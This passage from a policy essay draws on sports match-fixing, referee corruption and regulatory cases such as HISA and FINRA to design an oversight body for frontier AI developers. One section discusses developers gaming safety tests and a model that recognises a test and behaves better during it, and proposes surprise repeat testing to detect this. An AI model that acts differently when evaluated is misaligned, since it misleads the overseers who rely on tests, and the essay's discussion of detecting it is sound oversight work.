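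An honest wrestler might try harder with so much at stake, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort wouldn't explain. After winning one of these bouts late in a tournament, a wrestler was about ten percentage points less likely than usual to win the next meeting with the same opponent, as if returning a favour. The excess wins disappeared when the media were covering allegations of fixing and when the opponent was competing for a prize. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as clean. Bouts involving the clean wrestlers showed nothing unusual. When two allegedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely than usual to get it.

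This evidence is unusually strong, but Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, write that the sumo community ignored it. Proof came by accident, after police investigating wrestlers' bets on baseball seized some phones in July 2010 and later restored deleted messages, according to The Japan Times' *Texts point to bout fixing sumo floored* (2011). The Japan Times' *Bout fixing matches messages* (2011) reports that one wrestler asked an opponent to "hit hard at the faceoff and please go with the flow". AP's *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal* reports that other messages mentioned wrestlers "owing each other wins", which is what Duggan and Levitt had inferred from match results.

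The Japan Sumo Association punished 23 people. Hori and Iwamoto found that the wrestlers among them had, on average, been more involved in suspicious bouts than other wrestlers. The pattern had already shrunk by more than half after 2000, and from May 2011 the researchers could no longer detect it. They caution that wrestlers may have stopped fixing bouts or may have learned to hide it better.

### Basketball favourites who win by too little

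In American college basketball, a similar method produced a much less reliable result. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win. In point shaving, a bribed player on a team favoured by 14 points can help keep its winning margin to ten, so that gamblers who bet against the team collect even though it won.

In *Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers looked for the practice in 44,120 games. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving lather* (2006) reports that favourites overall beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but favourites by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time and fell just short unusually often. Assuming that the margins of honest games would fall evenly on either side of the spread, Wolfers estimated that about 6% of games with a strong favourite were suspect, or roughly 500 games in 16 seasons.

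*Point Shaving in College Basketball* (Bernhardt and Heston, 2010) found a similar pattern in games that had no betting line, where nobody had an obvious reason to shave points. *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?* (Gregory, 2018) showed how honest teams could produce it. A team with a big lead runs down the clock to protect it and scores less as a result, so big leads tend to shrink. Gregory built a model from first-half play and simulated second halves in which both teams played only to win. Wolfers's test gave about the same estimate of point shaving for these simulated games as for the real ones.

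Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, defended the original suspicion, finding that signs of point shaving grew with the incentive to cheat and were not significant in post-season games, when that incentive is weaker. But most later research rejected the claim that point shaving was widespread, according to *A case study in sports law analytics*. The sumo result has held up better because Duggan and Levitt tested the innocent explanation in several ways, while Wolfers's estimate depended on a single assumption about honest play.

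Some players take bribes. A gambler admitted in October to a scheme that paid college and Chinese professional players to underperform (Field Level Media, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*, 2026). The same month, a fixer in a college case was sentenced to six years in prison (Rybaltowski, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*, 2026).

Wolfers's test looked only for strong favourites that won narrowly, so it would have missed at least one proven fix. In December 2024, four Alabama State players took $2,000 from bettors to lose a game. Their team was already a six-point underdog and lost by 17. College sport's investigators learned about the players' group chat with the bettors by interviewing one of the four, according to Birmingham Star's *Four ex-Alabama St. players paid to fix game in 2024*.

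### How sure a tribunal has to be

In match-fixing cases, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) asks whether the evidence leaves it "comfortably satisfied", given how serious the allegation is. This standard is higher than the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. CAS doesn't express it as a number, but an alarm alone, with the 29% chance of being right from the example above, would fail even the balance of probabilities.

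The leading case on betting reports concerns Skënderbeu, an Albanian football club. Sportradar's monitoring for UEFA, European football's governing body, had flagged more than 50 of the club's matches. UEFA excluded the club from its competitions for the 2016/17 season, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the decision. The CAS panel treated the betting analysis as valuable evidence but wanted other supporting evidence to rule out legitimate reasons for the strange bets.

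Some of that support came from how Skënderbeu's players had behaved on the pitch. This is weaker evidence than a payment or a message, because people who know about suspicious bets may see clumsy defending as deliberate. In the base-rate example's terms, the second check is not fully independent of the first.

UEFA first excluded the club for one season, a quick measure to protect the competition. In 2018 it banned the club for ten years and fined it €1 million, and the CAS upheld that punishment the following year.

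### How corrupt officials were found

Tim Donaghy refereed in the NBA for 13 seasons. In 2007 FBI agents investigating organised crime in New York learned that he was betting on his own games and passing tips to gamblers. He pleaded guilty that August and received a 15-month prison sentence. The league's commissioner called him a "rogue, isolated criminal", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *NBA ref racism brought to light* (2007).

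The NBA graded Donaghy's calls throughout, but the league did not catch him that way. A lawyer hired by the league later found no proof that he had deliberately made wrong calls. In 2019 ESPN journalists compared his calls with the betting on 30 competitive games. The calls favoured the team with more money bet on it 23 times and the other team three times, and ESPN put the odds against this happening by chance at 6,155 to one. But the journalists, unlike the league at the time, already knew whose games to examine and which bets mattered.

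In Germany, other referees exposed Robert Hoyzer for fixing matches. In August 2004 he refereed a cup match between third-division Paderborn and top-division Hamburg. He gave Paderborn two doubtful penalties and sent off a Hamburg player, and Paderborn came from two goals down to win 4–2. Unusual bets on the match had attracted attention, but Hoyzer kept refereeing until January 2005, when four colleagues took their suspicions to the German football association. He denied the allegations, then confessed and told prosecutors about the gamblers who had paid him. A court sentenced him to two years and five months in prison.

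Turkey's case began with betting records rather than a suspicious match. In October 2025 the Turkish Football Federation announced that 371 of its 571 referees had betting accounts and that 152 of them were actively betting. It suspended 149, as La Nación's *Escándalo en el fútbol turco* (2026) reports. Referees may not bet on football at all, so the records were enough to prove the offence, though they did not show that anyone had fixed a match.

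The federation later extended the inquiry to players and club executives. In October 2026 it provisionally suspended 448 current and former executives, according to Tupikova's *Turkish FA Suspends 448 Club Officials for Betting* (2026). *Scandalo calcioscommesse in Turchia* (Calcio News 24, 2026) reports that two weeks later the federation's disciplinary board banned 147 of them for 45 days and cleared the other 301, about two-thirds, for lack of evidence. The suspension announcement had already linked those 301 to a scandal.

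A more serious allegation concerns the people who ran refereeing. On 29 September 2026 police detained the head of Turkey's refereeing board, his deputy and five others over alleged interference in how the board classified, graded and assigned referees. Prosecutors had used witnesses, complaints, expert reports, phone records and financial data, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye detains top football refereeing officials in corruption probe* (2026). *Turkish refereeing arrests deepen football governance scrutiny* (Brown, 2026) stresses that the authorities had announced no finding about any particular match. As in Italy's Calciopoli affair, the allegations concern control over referees' careers, and a model of betting odds would be unlikely to detect interference of that kind.

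| Case | Statistics and data | Police work | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Results showed a pattern years earlier | Recovered the messages, by accident | Former wrestlers named those involved |
| Donaghy | Supporting analysis, 12 years later | Discovered the scheme | Donaghy cooperated once caught |
| Hoyzer | Unusual bets drew attention | Pursued the gamblers | Four referees, then Hoyzer himself |
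| Turkish referees, 2025 | Account records proved they had bet | Began after the announcement | No known role |
| Turkish refereeing board, 2026 | Expert reports and financial data | Phone records and searches | Witnesses and complainants |

Statistics worked best when they showed investigators where to look or confirmed what an insider had said. To establish who had agreed to what, investigators needed a witness, a confession or private messages. Sports bodies usually can't seize phones or inspect bank accounts, so they depend on police. An adjudicator of AI developers would too, unless Congress gave it those powers.

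### Looking for corruption without a betting market

An adjudicator of AI developers faces two similar risks. One of its people might soften a ruling in return for money or a job. A developer might also game the assessment by making a model look safer in testing than it is in use.

Match-fixers have to bet to make a profit, and their bets expose them. A developer would profit from a lenient ruling by selling its model, and its sales would look the same after an honest approval. There are no betting odds to watch, so an adjudicator would have to rely on other signals.

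**Whistleblowers** could help with both risks. Hoyzer's colleagues knew him and the job well enough to notice what spectators had missed, and a developer's engineers would know if someone had prepared a special version of a model for testing. Like staff who challenge a ruling, these insiders would need protection, and so would anyone who publishes their claims. Hori and Iwamoto note that in November 2010 a Japanese publisher lost its appeal against paying damages for a magazine report on sumo fixing. The text messages came to light three months later.

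California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects developers' safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic risk. The adjudicator's own evaluators would need similar protection. Reports should also go to someone outside both the developer and the adjudicator, in case the people who handle complaints internally are themselves corrupt. In Turkey, police have detained people who served on the refereeing board last year and would have received referees' complaints.

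Financial disclosure is best suited to finding a compromised adjudicator. Besides reporting job approaches, evaluators could declare their shares and outside income, and an investigator could check these declarations against brokerage and payroll records. The Turkish federation used records this way and didn't need to prove that a bet had affected any decision. These checks can miss money hidden in a relative's name, and a promised job leaves no record until it begins.

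Disclosure would also raise many false alarms. Suppose two of an adjudicator's 200 staff are compromised, and checks flag 80% of compromised staff and 10% of honest ones. The checks would flag about 21 people, of whom probably only one or two would be compromised. The adjudicator should therefore move a flagged evaluator to another case while it makes inquiries, without announcing a suspicion. The case of the 301 Turkish executives illustrates the risk of making suspicions public.

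Incident reports are the closest thing to an outside signal, because they describe what a model did after people started using it. If the models an adjudicator approved kept causing incidents that it had forecast as unlikely, that would be a reason to investigate the adjudicator as well as grade it poorly. But an investigator couldn't tell from the incidents alone whether a ruling was corrupt or an honest mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also file the reports themselves, so a developer that had gamed an assessment would be the main source of evidence against itself.

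Surprise repeat tests are the best way to detect gaming. Sumo's suspicious pattern vanished while the media were watching, which suggests that an announced assessment may mostly measure how a developer behaves when it knows it is being assessed. For example, a filter might fail on 20 of 400 dangerous requests in the official test, then on 60 of 400 similar requests that the adjudicator sends through ordinary customer accounts a month later. A rise from 5% to 15% would almost never happen by chance.

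The adjudicator should then look for innocent causes, as betting analysts do. The developer may have updated the model or given some customers weaker safeguards for a legitimate reason, or the second set of requests may have been harder. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it without anyone at the developer intending this. If none of these explains the gap, investigators could examine version records and internal messages, the equivalent of the wrestlers' phones.

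Customer accounts wouldn't work for a model that the developer keeps for internal use. The adjudicator would need the right to arrive unannounced and test the copy that staff use. The developer might still notice the visit in time to change something, so whistleblowers would matter more for these models.

The response should depend on what the evidence proves. Once the adjudicator has confirmed the 15% failure rate on the model it approved, it should correct its finding and reconsider the approval, because users face the same danger whether or not anyone cheated. It could restrict the model temporarily while it investigates, much as UEFA first excluded Skënderbeu for one season. Fining the developer for deception, or ending an evaluator's career, should require a standard of proof something like "comfortable satisfaction", with evidence that doesn't come from the same test.

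## When the governing body itself is captured

Catching a corrupt official does little good if the governing body wanted the corrupt decision. The same organisation may write a sport's rules, sell its events, assign its officials and punish them. A few people at the top can then get the results they want even if most officials are honest.

Suppose a federation has 30 judges, five of whom will score as instructed, and a majority of a five-judge panel decides each contest. If the federation draws panels at random, the compliant judges will have a majority on about 2% of them. If its managers pick the panels, they can give the compliant judges a majority in any contest they care about, even though 25 of the 30 judges are honest.

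### Boxing at the Rio Olympics

At the 2016 Olympics in Rio, five judges scored each boxing match, and a computer randomly chose which three scores would count. This should have discouraged anyone from bribing a single judge. But several results looked wrong to most people watching, most famously the Irish boxer Michael Conlan's loss to the Russian Vladimir Nikitin. The sport's world body, then known as AIBA, stood down all 36 referees and judges it had used in Rio.

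In 2021 AIBA hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who had investigated Russian doping, to find out what had happened. He reported that senior people had manipulated matches and had used the qualifying tournaments as practice. They assigned compliant judges, and incompetent ones who would go along, to the matches they wanted to control, and other officials were afraid to object. As with Italy's partial lottery for referees, the random draw offered little protection, because the managers had already chosen the five judges.

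McLaren counted about eleven matches as manipulated or suspicious, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. AIBA paid for the inquiry, and its new leaders had an interest in blaming the old ones. McLaren's account of how AIBA chose its judges is probably more reliable than his count of suspect matches.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) could act against AIBA because it owned the Olympic Games. It suspended AIBA's recognition in 2019 over its finances, governance and refereeing, and ran the Olympic boxing in Tokyo. In 2023 it withdrew recognition, partly because the association still depended on money from Gazprom, a Russian state-controlled company. The IOC ran the boxing again in Paris in 2024. A new federation, World Boxing, received provisional recognition in 2025, and boxing kept its place in the 2028 Games.

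The IOC finally withdrew its recognition of AIBA nearly seven years after the Rio Games. It managed without AIBA because it could organise two tournaments itself while a replacement grew. Similarly, the supervisor of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI would need enough staff and computing power to test models itself for a year or two. Otherwise, the supervisor would hesitate to dismiss a captured SRO, and the SRO would know that the threat of dismissal was weak.

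### A separate integrity agency for tennis

Tennis took corruption investigations away from the bodies that run its tournaments and gave them to the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which began work in 2021 after an independent review led by the barrister Adam Lewis. Its board started with five independent members and four from tennis. The agency can demand interviews, phones and financial records from players and officials, and can suspend them while it investigates. Independent hearing officers decide contested cases.

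In 2023 the ITIA banned seven Belgian players after a criminal case over a match-fixing network. It has power only over people who have agreed to the sport's rules, so it relied on the Belgian authorities to deal with the fixer. The number of bans doesn't show whether corruption has fallen, because an agency that improved would probably catch more people at first.

The two professional tours, the international federation and the four Grand Slam tournaments pay for the ITIA and have kept control of some of the decisions that most affect the temptation to cheat. Lewis's review blamed part of the problem on the federation's sale of live scores from its smallest tournaments, which let people bet on players who earned too little to cover their costs. The agency can ban a player who takes a bribe at such a tournament, but it can't stop the federation from selling the scores. An AI integrity agency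 would have a similar weakness if it could punish an engineer for faking a test but had no say over how much time the company allowed for testing.

Governments can also undo a separation. Queensland will combine its racing integrity commission with Racing Queensland, the body that runs the sport, ten years after separating them (Tupikova, 2026, *Queensland Will Fold Its Racing Integrity Commission Into Racing Queensland*).

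### A regulator created by Parliament

England's Football Governance Act 2025 created the Independent Football Regulator, a public body that will license the 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions. It will check clubs' owners and finances, and it can impose a settlement if the leagues cannot agree on how to share money. It has no role in refereeing. Clubs pay for it through a levy but do not choose its board.

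The culture secretary appoints the regulator's chair. Lisa Nandy chose David Kogan, a media executive who had donated to the Labour Party and to her 2020 leadership campaign. In November 2025 the Commissioner for Public Appointments found that Nandy had broken the appointments code, partly by failing to declare the donations in time. She apologised and Kogan kept the job. Nobody showed that the donations had affected a decision about a club, but the regulator had made few decisions by then.

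The previous government's bill would also have required the regulator to consider Britain's foreign and trade policy when it vetted owners, some of whom have close ties to foreign states. UEFA warned in 2024 that government interference could lead to England's exclusion from its competitions. The new government dropped the clause. The regulator is introducing its powers in stages, with full licensing planned for the 2027/28 season, so it is too early to judge its results.

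### Horse racing's private regulator

American horse racing already has an SRO of the kind that Google and others propose for AI. In 2020, Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a private non-profit that writes national rules on doping, medication and track safety for thoroughbred racing, to replace a patchwork of state rules. Its supervisor, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), publishes each proposed rule for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it.

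The board of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) has nine members, five from outside the industry and four from different parts of it, such as trainers, vets and racetracks. A contractor, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, tests the horses and prosecutes violations. A trainer can be liable for a banned substance without having known about it. According to *Off to the Races*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, HISA and the contractor jointly choose the arbitrator for contested cases, so the accused has no say in who decides.

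The industry pays for all of this and has fought over how to divide the cost. HISA at first based its charges partly on purses, the prize money for each race. Suppose two tracks each have 1,000 starts (a start is one horse running in one race), but one offers $80 million in purses and the other $20 million. If they split a $1 million bill purely in proportion to purses, the richer track would pay $800,000. If they split it by starts, each would pay $500,000. Churchill Downs, which hosts the Kentucky Derby, challenged a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court found HISA's purse-weighted formula "arbitrary and capricious", and HISA now charges per start.

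HISA's main claim to success is that fewer horses die. Harness Racing Update's *Supreme Court will not hear case challenging HISA's legality* quotes its chair, Charles Scheeler, citing a 38% decline in deaths in 2024. That figure compared one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so part of the decline may be luck. The annual figures also improved.

| Race-related deaths per 1,000 starts | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
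|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks under HISA | 1.23 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Other tracks | 1.63 | 1.76 | +0.13 |

Subtracting the second change from the first, as in the studies of empty stadiums, gives 0.46 fewer deaths per 1,000 starts at HISA's tracks. However, HISA's safety rules took effect in July 2022, so both years came after the reform. The tracks outside HISA are fewer and differ in other ways. The national rate had already fallen from 2.00 in 2009 to 1.39 in 2021, before HISA had any rules. The figures leave out deaths in training, and HISA publishes the figures itself, though its reputation depends on them. HISA may well have saved horses, but these figures can't show how many.

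Many of the people HISA regulates dislike it. The president of the US Trotting Association, which represents a form of racing outside HISA's control, says HISA cost the thoroughbred industry more than $250 million through 2025, according to Horse Race Insider's *Investigation Called For*. The association and two other groups asked the FTC to investigate how someone with valid credentials had allegedly viewed confidential veterinary records for about six weeks before HISA noticed. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* that Churchill Downs separately asked for a review of HISA's governance, transparency and technology controls. These critics have their own interests, but a similar data problem would be far more serious in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an SRO that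 tested every developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

### Can a private body search a barn?

Opponents of HISA have also argued for years that Congress can't give a private body this much power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down HISA's rule-making because the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. The FTC had told people who objected to a rule on horseshoes that it had no power to question HISA's view. Congress then let the FTC change HISA's rules, and all three appeals courts that have considered the new arrangement have accepted it.

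Courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, in an opinion by Duncan (2026). HISA and its contractor can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine later, but the fine usually takes effect before then. In one case, private investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two forgotten buckets of a newly banned substance. The vet was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the case. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police and the mayor reviewing the fines afterwards.

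The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its control over the rules to limit searches or require HISA to get approval first. Duncan replied that an agency can't use a rule to change a division of work that Congress wrote into the statute.

The Fifth Circuit put its decision on hold, so HISA continues to operate in most of the region. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear their case, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government responded in August. Its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes HISA as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, a much smaller role than the one Duncan found in the statute.

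HISA had defended itself by pointing to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Duncan thought the SEC had much more control over FINRA.

| Power of the supervisor | SEC over FINRA | FTC over HISA |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
| Investigate and sue violators itself | Yes | No |
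| Remove board members | Yes, for cause | No |
| End the private body's role | Yes | No |

An AI SRO that copied HISA's enforcement arrangements could therefore spend years in court. FINRA's arrangements would be safer to copy, but they might not survive a legal challenge, since Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional.

Thomas would answer much of the objection by letting the supervisor enforce rules directly against developers. The SRO would handle routine examinations and lighter penalties, and the supervisor would handle major violations. If the SRO became too friendly with its members, a developer still could not escape punishment just by influencing the SRO.

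### Twelve public seats and ten from industry

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A majority is 12, so the industry governors can win a vote if they all vote together and two public governors join them. If each public governor had an independent 10% chance of siding with industry, at least two would do so about 34% of the time. On HISA's board, the four industry members need only one of the other five members to join them, which would happen 41% of the time under the same assumption. If FINRA's board instead had 15 public governors and seven from industry, industry would need five public votes and would get them only about 1% of the time.

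Real votes are not independent, and industry governors will not always agree. AI developers compete fiercely, and Thomas expects them to want their rivals scrutinised. But they will probably agree when a rule would burden all of them, or would burden smaller competitors more. The public majority matters most in those votes. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, but that margin seems too small. A larger majority would leave the board with less expertise, though staff would still draft the rules and run the tests.

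The Council on Foreign Relations describes another danger, "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest after they join. For example, a professor might join the board with no ties to AI companies and accept a developer's research grant two years later. An annual check of outside income would catch this better than a check at appointment.

Control over nominations could matter as much as the number of seats. Under Thomas's design, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, who would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors whom developers respect. But if the board had ten industry governors, six of them could block any candidate for an independent seat, so developers could keep out the people most likely to be strict. The design could instead let industry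 governors publish their objections and leave the decision to the independent ones.

FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find paying them cheaper than complying. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA did not apply a new warning label to any brokerage in the first year it was available, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is hardly neutral, but FINRA's choice not to use the label is a matter of record.

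### Expertise, speed and the interests of incumbents

The main argument for an SRO is that it could pay for expertise the government can't afford. Thomas points out that Congress does not write laws letting civil servants earn $1 million a year. An SRO funded by a levy could pay such salaries without asking Congress for money each year. It could also draw on engineers who know which tests have stopped working.

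The argument about speed is weaker. HISA's safety rules took effect about 18 months after Congress created it, and its doping programme took almost two and a half years. England's public regulator planned to have licensing in place about two years after the act that created it. An SRO might still revise its rules faster once it existed, but Thomas concedes that its best strategy could be to write one acceptable set and stop. He would let the supervisor set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write the rule itself if the SRO failed to.

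Incumbents may also write rules that suit themselves. A rule requiring $20 million of tests per model would cost 0.04% of a year's revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, and 10% for one earning $200 million. The large developer could sincerely support the rule on safety grounds while knowing that it would hurt its smaller rival more.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, could face a harder problem. They could not comply with an SRO rule requiring developers to monitor how people used their models, because the models run on other people's computers. Such a rule might be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, but it would also remove a source of cheap competition for most of the board.

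Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO and have the government supervisor write their rules. This sensibly prevents competitors from writing those rules, but open-weight developers would still have no vote on the general standards that the supervisor might borrow from the SRO. It would help if the supervisor also published an estimate of what each proposed rule would cost non-members and accepted other ways of reaching the same level of safety. Thomas also suggests testing open-weight models at public expense and keeping a registry of those that pass, so that companies using the same model would not all pay for the same tests.

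The membership threshold needs similar protection. Thomas would start with roughly the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and let the supervisor change it. If the SRO controlled the threshold, incumbents could raise it to deny a growing rival a vote, or lower it to impose costs on companies that posed little danger.

Money can influence the standards even when no single developer controls the levy. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that no AI company's money should pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Writing standards costs less than testing, so this separation should be affordable, but it would need another reliable source of money.

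### When the government captures the adjudicator

Capture by developers would look different from capture by government. An SRO captured by developers might set a failure limit of 50% for everybody, so that the pathogen filter that failed in 9 of 20 attempts would pass. One captured by the government might set a strict limit but excuse a developer that the White House favoured, or reject a better filter from a developer it disliked. The tests could be accurate in both cases. Comparing rulings on similar evidence from different developers would help to reveal favouritism, but not a standard that was equally lax for all of them.

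Political control of the supervisor has become harder to prevent. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in 2025, although the law allowed removal only for specified causes. Thomas describes the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as allowing the president to remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Putting an AI SRO under the SEC instead of the Commerce Department would therefore do little to keep politics out. Horse racing has the same problem, because the FTC supervises HISA.

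The US government had already intervened in AI releases in 2026. Export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed one of its own at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's moves excessive. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they also had no settled rules to follow and no independent body to judge the dispute.

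Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because Burns had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. The administration could have removed Burns to prevent capture by a developer or to exert political control over the office, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

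Thomas's main protection against government capture is the SRO's board. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could veto new governors but not choose them. With six-year terms and 12 independent seats, two seats would come up each year, so one administration could veto candidates for eight of the 12 during a four-year term. By repeatedly using its veto, it could leave seats empty until the industry governors had a majority. Letting governors stay until their successors took office would prevent this.

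Some safeguards against one kind of capture make the other more likely.

| Safeguard | Capture by developers | Capture by government |
|---|---|---|
| Large independent majority, nominated without an industry veto | Less likely | Less likely, if the government does not choose the nominators |
| Supervisor can rewrite rules and enforce them | Less likely | More likely |
| Only the board can remove governors | More likely | Less likely |
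| Minimum and maximum levy set by statute | Less likely | Less likely |
| Published votes, with reasons and results for each developer | Less likely | Less likely |

The third safeguard also creates a legal problem. Duncan counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors as one reason FINRA was more subordinate to its supervisor than HISA. A board whose members the government could not remove would be better protected from the president, but a court might find it too independent to use government power.

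A compromise would let the supervisor remove a governor only for proven misconduct, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Thomas already wants similar limits on the supervisor's power to rewrite rules, including public comment, a reasoned explanation and judicial review. A determined president could still intervene, but would have to do so publicly, and a court could reverse the decision. These limits would help less if the government and the developers both wanted a lenient standard. The independent governors might then be the only people with the authority to object, and they would need the right to publish a dissent without the supervisor's permission.

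## Appeals, explanations and acceptance of rulings

An honest and accurate adjudicator can still be unpopular. English football has had this problem since the Premier League introduced video review (VAR) in 2019. VAR corrects most of the errors referees make in the decisions it covers, but most supporters say they are unhappy with it.

### More accurate and less popular

In 2024 Wolverhampton Wanderers asked the other Premier League clubs to scrap VAR. The club listed nine reasons, including long delays, muted goal celebrations and hostility towards officials. It needed 14 of the 20 votes and got only its own, according to BBC's *Premier League clubs vote in favour of keeping VAR*. The clubs had little financial reason to drop VAR, since the league had committed to paying for it whether or not they used it. In a statement quoted in Inside World Football's *Premier League clubs vote to keep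 VAR but demand improvements*, the league said VAR "produces more accurate decision-making" but needed improving.

Supporters give a different answer. Daily Sabah's *Over 75% of Premier League fans want VAR out* reports that the Football Supporters' Association (FSA) ran an online poll from 26 February to 23 March 2026. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026) gives the poll's main question. YouGov's *Premier League fans still say VAR is working badly* asked separately about VAR's performance and its future. Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026) covers two smaller surveys.

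| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSA | 7,981 supporters of Premier League clubs | Whether they support VAR overall | 75.7% said no |
| YouGov | Premier League fans | How well VAR has worked, and whether to abandon it | 59% said badly; 18% would abandon it entirely |
| Newcastle trust, summer 2026 | Newcastle supporters | Satisfaction with parts of VAR | 95% unhappy with the time taken, 67% with accuracy |
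| Newcastle trust, autumn 2026 | 152 people in its WhatsApp community | How well VAR corrects clear and obvious errors | 75% said it interferes in marginal calls; 62% said it misses clear errors |

The FSA's wording doesn't separate people who want to scrap VAR from people who want to change it, which may explain much of the gap between its 75.7% and YouGov's 18%. Supporters also chose whether to answer the FSA's poll, and angry people are more likely to respond. But both surveys found that most fans were dissatisfied.

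More than 70% of the FSA's respondents disagreed that VAR had made refereeing more accurate, according to RTÉ's *Survey reveals three quarters of fans oppose use of VAR*, but according to the best available count, it had. Perhaps people soon forget an error that VAR corrects, while television replays the ones it misses all week. VAR's drawbacks are also easier to notice than its benefits, because everyone in the stadium waits but only one team gains from a correction.

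The average VAR delay this season is 37 seconds. The Newcastle United Supporters Trust points out that an average can hide the long reviews people remember, so it would like to know how many reviews take more than a minute.

An AI adjudicator would have a harder time getting credit for accuracy than sports officials do, because users notice when a model arrives late but nobody sees the catastrophe prevented by refusing to approve one. The adjudicator could at least publish how long its rulings take, including the slowest, so that people can judge whether the delays are reasonable.

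### Whose acceptance counts

Norway's football federation introduced VAR in 2023, before its member-run clubs could agree on a position (Associated Press, 2025). Supporters threw tennis balls and fishcakes onto pitches in protest. In January 2025, the 32 clubs in the top two divisions voted 19–13 to scrap VAR. Only the top division uses it, and Josimar's *The house of Lise* reports that the clubs with experience of it voted 13–6 against.

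The federation's congress voted 321 to 129 (71%) to keep VAR, although 68% of the clubs that had played with it were opposed. According to Inside World Football's *Norwegian FA members vote to keep VAR*, grassroots clubs that don't use VAR decided the result.

In 2024, Sweden's federation dropped its plans for VAR because clubs opposed them. Members hold most of the votes in Swedish clubs, and many members had told their boards to oppose VAR.

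In England, the clubs wanted VAR but the supporters didn't. In Norway, clubs that didn't use VAR outvoted the clubs that did. An AI adjudicator could similarly satisfy developers but have no public support, or the reverse. Norway's experience also suggests consulting people before the adjudicator starts work, when they can still affect its design.

### Whether explanations help

Football's lawmakers approved in-stadium VAR announcements in March 2025 (FIFA, 2025). After a review, the referee tells the crowd the decision and the reason for it. More than half of the FSA's respondents supported the announcements, which were new to the Premier League that season. But more than 75% were still unclear, when watching in a stadium, about why officials were using VAR, according to The Independent's *Fans give damning assessment of VAR in new survey* (2026).

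None of these surveys compared matches with and without announcements, so they can't show whether hearing a reason makes people more willing to accept a decision. The closest comparison is from Newcastle, where 83% of supporters disliked VAR's effect in the stadium and 78% disliked its effect on television. The trust suggests that replays and explanations account for the difference, but the difference is small, and stoppages also do less to spoil the atmosphere for people watching at home.

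Better evidence comes from outside sport. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts. Their views of both depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won. This supports giving the loser a hearing and an honest account of the decision, though people who already trust the courts may be more likely to consider a procedure fair.

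An AI adjudicator could directly test how explanations affect acceptance by showing randomly chosen members of the public the same ruling with full reasons, redacted reasons or no reasons, then asking whether they accept it. The redacted version matters most because the public would usually see that one.

### Why sport lets wrong calls stand

In June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga needed one more out for a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. The umpire Jim Joyce called the next runner safe. Replays showed that the runner was out, and Joyce apologised that night. Baseball's commissioner, Bud Selig, let the call stand.

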